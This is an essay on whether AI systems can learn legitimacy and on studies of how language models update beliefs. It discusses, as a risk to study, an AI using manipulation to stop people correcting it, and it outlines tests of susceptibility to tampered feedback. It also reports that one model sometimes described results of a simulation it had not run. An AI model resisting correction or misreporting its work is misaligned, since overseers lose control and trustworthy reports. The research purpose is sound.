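Suppose each round of review removes half of the system's mistakes about legitimacy but also introduces new ones. If the new mistakes equal 10% of the total before that round, the total falls to 60% of its original size after one round and to less than 1% after ten. If they equal 60%, the total grows by 10% each round and more than doubles after ten.

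Counting mistakes may not be the right way to measure error, though. Demski admits that legitimacy is fragile in some respects. A system that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses a few could still cause a catastrophe, because it might use one of those few to stop people from correcting it. So he needs a measure under which a small error can't be disastrous, and he doesn't yet have one. He hopes results from learning theory could make a system cautious wherever reasonable interpretations of its training conflict.

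One commenter on the essay thinks the problem is conflict more than fragility. People hold several ideas of legitimacy at once, and these can lead to incompatible results when people use them to settle their own disagreements. Suppose one town leaves disputed questions to a panel of experts and another leaves them to a public assembly. If each town uses its own procedure to settle who should decide, the panel may well choose panels and the assembly may choose assemblies. The commenter suggests making choices that seem legitimate at each step, without demanding a guarantee for every principle.

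Another commenter sees legitimacy as part of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an older proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This commenter expects approximate legitimacy to improve itself more reliably than corrigibility, but warns that it could still be fragile and that researchers need to understand why it works before relying on it. A third commenter would let one part of a system examine dangerous or manipulative ideas if the other parts are protected from their influence.

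### How to test a criterion

A criterion for trustworthy thinking has to reject some processes that judge themselves trustworthy. To test a criterion, researchers could apply it to many forecasters and have sceptics bet against all of them on questions whose answers are withheld. The researchers should record which forecasters the criterion rejects before they see the results. The criterion fails if the sceptics win as much from the forecasters it accepts as from those it rejects.

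Testing legitimacy in an AI system would also require cases of manipulation that weren't in its training. Researchers could tamper with the system's feedback in some cases and give it honest but unwelcome corrections in others, then measure how often it accepts the tampered feedback and rejects the honest corrections. They couldn't rely on the system's own judgment of which corrections were honest, for the same reason that Roxanne can't check her gauge by reading it.

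If a system passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, researchers can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tests like those. But a system that searches for ways to influence people may find the remaining failures, just as the search for Alice's favourite argument found the ten fallacies. The tests would need to include people and other AI systems trying hard to find such cases.

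To test whether errors shrink, researchers could start several copies of a system with different, deliberately flawed ideas of legitimacy and have people correct each copy over many rounds. Demski's argument would gain support if the copies came to agree with one another and also did better on the withheld cases. The commenters' objections would be right if some copies grew more confident in their original flawed ideas, or if several settled on incompatible standards that were each legitimate by their own criteria.

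## How language models revise their beliefs

Researchers can test these ideas on language models. A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking a next word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Many recent models can also write out pages of reasoning before they answer.

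Researchers have asked whether a model's next-word probabilities behave like a Bayesian posterior, whether the probabilities it states in words are coherent, and whether long reasoning moves them in a predictable direction. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Predicting the next word

In one sense, every language model conditions perfectly. The probability it gives a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each word given the words before it, so its forecast for the tenth word after reading nine is the conditional probability implied by its own distribution over texts. This would also be true of a model with random parameters, so it is no evidence of how well a model learns. As with Vovk's theorem about records of forecasts, the claim that a model is Bayesian has content only if someone specifies the model's hypotheses.

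If a prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, lists several countries with their capitals and then one more country, the model will often supply its capital without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. In work published in 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that the model uses the examples as evidence about which hidden task produced them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes their result as a proof, given certain assumptions, about an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes, with support from experiments on artificial data. The result doesn't prove that models process ordinary prompts this way.

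Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models have the martingale property, as Bayesian updating requires. Suppose a prompt lists tosses of a coin. Someone who thinks their order is irrelevant must give heads the same probability on the next toss as on the tenth toss from now. So if a Bayesian model extends the list with tosses it generates, its average forecast across many continuations shouldn't drift. In simulated tasks of this kind the forecasts did drift, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian in general. They accepted departures in finer features of the distribution that rarely matter in practice.

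A model that fails this test might still be conditioning on a prior in which sequences tend to have a direction, as many sequences in real text do. The drift is a fault by both strict and radical standards only if the model accepts that order doesn't matter. In that case, the model is giving different probabilities to claims that it should consider equally likely.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answer the same question repeatedly in one long text. Its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already included five answers sampled separately from the model. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property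 but doesn't prove it. The model's own earlier answers also add no information about the question, so the stability shows that its answers are consistent, not that they are accurate.

### The price of getting the order wrong

An ideal Bayesian who considers the order of examples irrelevant gives the same forecast in any order, but language models often change their forecasts when the examples are shuffled. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this and ask how much it worsens the forecasts, using the same penalty in bits that measured the referee's losses on his coin.

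Suppose the right forecast is 60%, and a model gives 50% when it reads the examples in one order and 70% when it reads them in another. The expected log loss of each forecast is about 0.03 bits higher than that of a 60% forecast. The two forecasts average to 60%, so all of the extra loss comes from relying on a single order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected loss is always the sum of the averaged forecast's loss and an extra loss from using one order.

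They gave two Qwen2.5 models lists of 256 random symbols and compared their forecasts with a Bayesian's:

| Model | Extra cost with two symbols | Extra cost with four symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

These losses are small compared with the referee's 0.085 bits per toss. Chlon and colleagues gave equal probabilities a 1% weight in each forecast, which guards against very large penalties.

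After 256 symbols, though, a Bayesian's forecast is almost the same as copying the frequencies so far, so short lists are a better test. After one symbol, copying the frequencies gives that symbol 100% and the other three 0%. The Qwen models' forecasts, averaged over orders, gave as much as 68% to symbols that hadn't yet appeared, and stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian's. This is good evidence that the models do something closer to Bayesian prediction than to copying frequencies, at least with random symbols.

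Other researchers have looked for belief updating inside the model. Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on all earlier positions at once. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied transformers trained on data from processes with hidden states. A linear formula could recover an ideal observer's credences about the hidden state from the network's internal activity.

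An ideal observer of a sequence of symbols updates its beliefs after each symbol, starting from the result of the previous update. A transformer's attention mechanism instead processes the earlier symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to respect this constraint, and derived in detail the internal patterns they then found in the networks. They call the result partial Bayesian inference. It supports using Bayes' rule as a design standard for a machine with known limits. But these networks were trained on artificial processes simple enough to analyse, and nobody can write down the equations for optimal prediction of ordinary text.

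### Whether larger models come closer

A language model is guaranteed to condition perfectly on its own distribution over texts, but only for words in the order it reads them. It may still treat "Austen" followed by a description of her novels inconsistently with the same description followed by "Austen". In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) based a test on this possible inconsistency.

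In one of their examples, the speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They measured the odds of "Austen" against "Shakespeare" before and after the evidence. Separately, they measured how much more likely the model considered the evidence after each name. By Bayes' rule, that ratio should equal the change in the odds. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation, with models from five families. Some of the results were:

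| Model | Parameters | Correlation between actual and Bayesian changes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The correlation rose with size in nearly every case. But even the largest model changed its log odds only about half as much as it should. If the evidence favoured Austen by 4 to 1, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 4, whereas a slope of 0.48 would multiply them by about 2. Tempering with a fixed power would have the same effect. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the models may under-update less than the slope suggests.

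All these models had learned only to predict text, without later training to answer questions or reason. Earlier, in 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *BayesBench* (2026) tests models on evidence that arrives over several turns of conversation. It reports that larger models infer more from the evidence, but that taking an active part in the conversation can bias how a model accumulates it.

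*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, along with others. Each model saw up to 16 pieces of evidence about whether a scientific claim was supported. Claude Opus 5 moved least towards the truth. On average, the evidence multiplied its odds on the right answer by about 1.4, which would raise a credence of 50% to 58%. Qwen3, answering without long reasoning, moved most, by a factor of about 2.7, which would raise 50% to 73%. A model that overreacts to everything can also move a long way, and one that already knows a field well has less to learn, so these figures don't make Qwen3 the better Bayesian. To judge the size of a change, researchers need to know how strong the evidence was.

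### Probabilities stated in words

People who use a language model usually see its words and not its next-word probabilities. If a user asks how likely rain is, the model can output "70%". Users can most easily check whether several such answers are consistent with each other.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked language models separate probability questions about pairs of events, then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero. For instance, subtracting the probabilities of rain with a flood and rain without a flood from the probability of rain should give zero. Someone who answers 50% to all three questions gets −50%. The models' sums also differed from zero.

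Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, constructed Dutch books from newer models' answers. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three kinds of incoherence. A model would be incoherent, for example, if it considered a film more likely to be rated at least 95% than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and kind of incoherence. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

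A language model in a new chat has no access to its answers from the last one. It resembles the crossword solvers described by Elga and Rayo, whose credences depend on what has come to mind, except that nothing from the earlier chat can be recalled. Incoherence across chats still matters to anyone who runs hundreds of copies of a model and combines their answers. If two copies priced the same bet differently, a bookmaker could buy it from one and sell it to the other at a profit, and neither chat would contain a record of both trades.

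Filbry and colleagues then used two tasks to test how models update their beliefs. In one, models that didn't know the list of 40 animals played twenty questions to guess which one the experimenters had chosen. In the other, they had to identify invented proteins from the results of invented experiments, and the prompt gave the starting probabilities and likelihoods. Five models from different years answered without reasoning, and all did badly. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's.

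Three of the models could also reason before answering. On the simpler protein problems, reasoning brought them close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's success throughout. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma's guesses also stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. On harder protein problems, which have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but sometimes reported results from one it hadn't run. When the experimenters let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

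This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule when given a prior and likelihoods. It is weaker evidence about how they revise their own opinions. The comparison between answers with and without reasoning should also trouble a strict Bayesian, because the model has the same evidence in both cases. When it reasons its way from a poor answer to the correct posterior, it improves its credences without observing anything new. The later answer is right by the standard of strict updating, but the model didn't reach it by conditioning on an observation.

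### Training a model to update

Developers can also train a model to behave like a Bayesian. Qiu and colleagues used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Over five rounds, the assistant must infer how much the user cares about price, departure time, duration and number of stops. They trained one copy of the model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes.

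*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these models more closely, mainly versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The copy trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true choices. The original model was near the one in three expected from guessing. Because the first copy was trained to match the Bayesian, its higher agreement alone doesn't show that it understood users better.

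Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode approximate credences about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, and more accurately from the copy with the Bayesian teacher. When they transferred that copy's internal credences into the copy trained on true choices, the second copy agreed with the Bayesian more often, though still less often than the first. The copy trained on true choices also held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations, so a model can have a fairly good credence internally and still fail to act on it.

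### Reasoning that drifts

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in a model's beliefs as it reasons. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, questions about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated at each step how strongly it supported the claim.

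The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts how much this rating will change, given its earlier value. If the score is 0.10 and a rating of 50% does not change on average, a rating of 80% will rise to an average of 83% at the next step, and a rating of 20% will fall to an average of 17%. A bookmaker who knew this could profit on average by buying tickets from the model at 80 cents and selling them back at about 83.

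When a single model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for future events, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. Forecasts of future events also tended to be less accurate when scores were higher.

Random errors in the ratings can't explain this result. If a first rating is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which lowers the score. A more serious worry is that the ratings reflect the text rather than the model's credence. A model that has already settled on an answer may open with a balanced summary and give arguments for that answer only later. The reader's rating would then rise even though the model's credence hadn't changed.

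The score also misses some kinds of drift. If reasoning raised every credence by five points, the slope would be zero, but a bookmaker could still profit. And the martingale property concerns what an agent itself expects, whereas He and colleagues measured averages over many questions. A model that can't know about its drift isn't incoherent on the first question. But if it kept drifting like this, it wouldn't count as a logical inductor, because a very simple trader could exploit it.

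*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests how longer reasoning could make a model more confident without making it right more often. Suppose that a model picks an answer at the start, that everything it writes afterwards is more likely to support that answer, and that it bases its confidence on how coherent the text is. It would then be treating arguments shaped by its first answer as independent evidence for that answer. The paper proves that the result follows from these assumptions, but not that real models work this way.

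### When thinking longer loses the right answer

Some researchers worry that a model can reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the probability that the model's answer would be correct if someone stopped it now from the probability that its final answer will be correct.

An accurate forecast of a model's final answer can't drift predictably as the model reasons, because it already takes the remaining reasoning into account. The quality of the model's current answer can still change predictably, because "my current answer is right" refers to a different answer each time the model changes its answer. Similarly, a student can coherently work on a problem for an hour because she expects to be right more often afterward.

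Zhou and colleagues stopped a small reasoning model at regular intervals as it worked on mathematics problems, and found 379 points at which it had a correct answer. They let it continue four times from each point. Continuing lowered its chance of being correct by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times from 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

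At 90 of these points they inserted a false remark into the model's own reasoning that it had made an error and that the answer was some wrong number. When they stopped the model right after the remark, it answered correctly only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it ended up correct 94% of the time, almost as often as without the remark. This fits Demski's advice to trust a process of thinking rather than whatever belief the agent has at a given moment.

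The same study explains why models often seem to get worse with longer reasoning. Suppose four attempts are in progress and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among those still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In the small model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by about 8 points in the second half of the allowed reasoning. The attempts still running improved by 8.5 points, but correct attempts finishing early lowered the group's accuracy by 16.8. Zhou and colleagues found similar improvement in all six models they tested, though with a much longer reasoning limit it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

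### What counts as a model's credence

Studies so far have estimated a model's credences from its next-word probabilities, its stated percentages, its internal activity and another model's ratings. Critics can reasonably question whether any of these measures what the model believes.

A model's next-word probabilities reflect phrasing as well as belief. A model may give "Austen" a low probability because "Jane" is likely to come first. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not guide a model's actions. A model's stated percentages depend on how people ask for them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier findings that when people ask a model directly for one probability, its answers cluster near the extremes, with stated confidence mostly between 80% and 100%. Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, reduces the error for some models.

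*BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states, and compares its stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from its stated prior. This is a valid test of what users see, but it can't show whether anything else in the model depends on those probabilities.

Ramsey's link between credences and bets is more useful here because it lets us test whether a stated probability predicts what the model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief for each case from many different responses. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. In weak models it had much less, and the inferred belief was less coherently related to their actions.

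For capable models, then, a stated probability is a reasonable measure of something that guides behaviour. But as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, an agent can sincerely act on the probabilities it reports even if they break the probability axioms. If a small change of wording moves a model from 60% to 75%, a test that words the question differently before and after the evidence will count that change as an update. Researchers can control for this by using the same set of wordings both times and including trials with no new evidence.

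### Telling a bounded Bayesian from a coherent non-Bayesian

In an experiment on a language model, researchers can restart identical copies from the same point and know every word each copy has received, which would be impossible with a person. Hidden evidence of the kind Vovk's theorem relies on can reach a copy only if the researchers supply it.

Suppose researchers withhold the answers to several hundred questions from copies of a language model. For each question, one group of copies reads a list of possible reports and states its prior and likelihoods. Bayes' rule then gives a target credence, say 60%, for copies that read the report that actually arrives. A second group reads that report, thinks for as long as the first group did, and states its new credence. The thinking times must match because otherwise a defender of strict updating could attribute any difference between the new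 credence and the target to the extra thought. The researchers then repeat the experiment with increasingly long thinking times.

| What happens as both groups think longer | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| New credences converge on the target | The model is a bounded Bayesian |
| They still differ from the target, unpredictably, and are more accurate | The model is coherent but not Bayesian |
| They still differ unpredictably, and are less accurate | The differences are noise |
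| They differ in a predictable direction | The model is at fault by strict and radical standards |

For example, the second group might end at 50% on half of the questions and at 70% on the rest. If the claims turn out true 50% and 70% of the time respectively, the average squared penalty is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for staying at 60%. If 60% of the claims in each half turn out true, the penalty is 0.25. With about 700 questions, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement from 0.24 to 0.23.

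The closest existing test is the game of twenty questions, in which reasoning brought the models closer to the Bayesian target. But a yes-or-no answer about an animal rarely suggests a possibility that the player hasn't considered, and the protein task supplied all the likelihoods in advance. A fair test would include some reports that aren't on the first group's list, like the neighbour's news about the sluice gate. The first group has no likelihoods for those reports, so Bayes' rule gives no target, and the researchers would have to compare the two groups' credences by accuracy alone.
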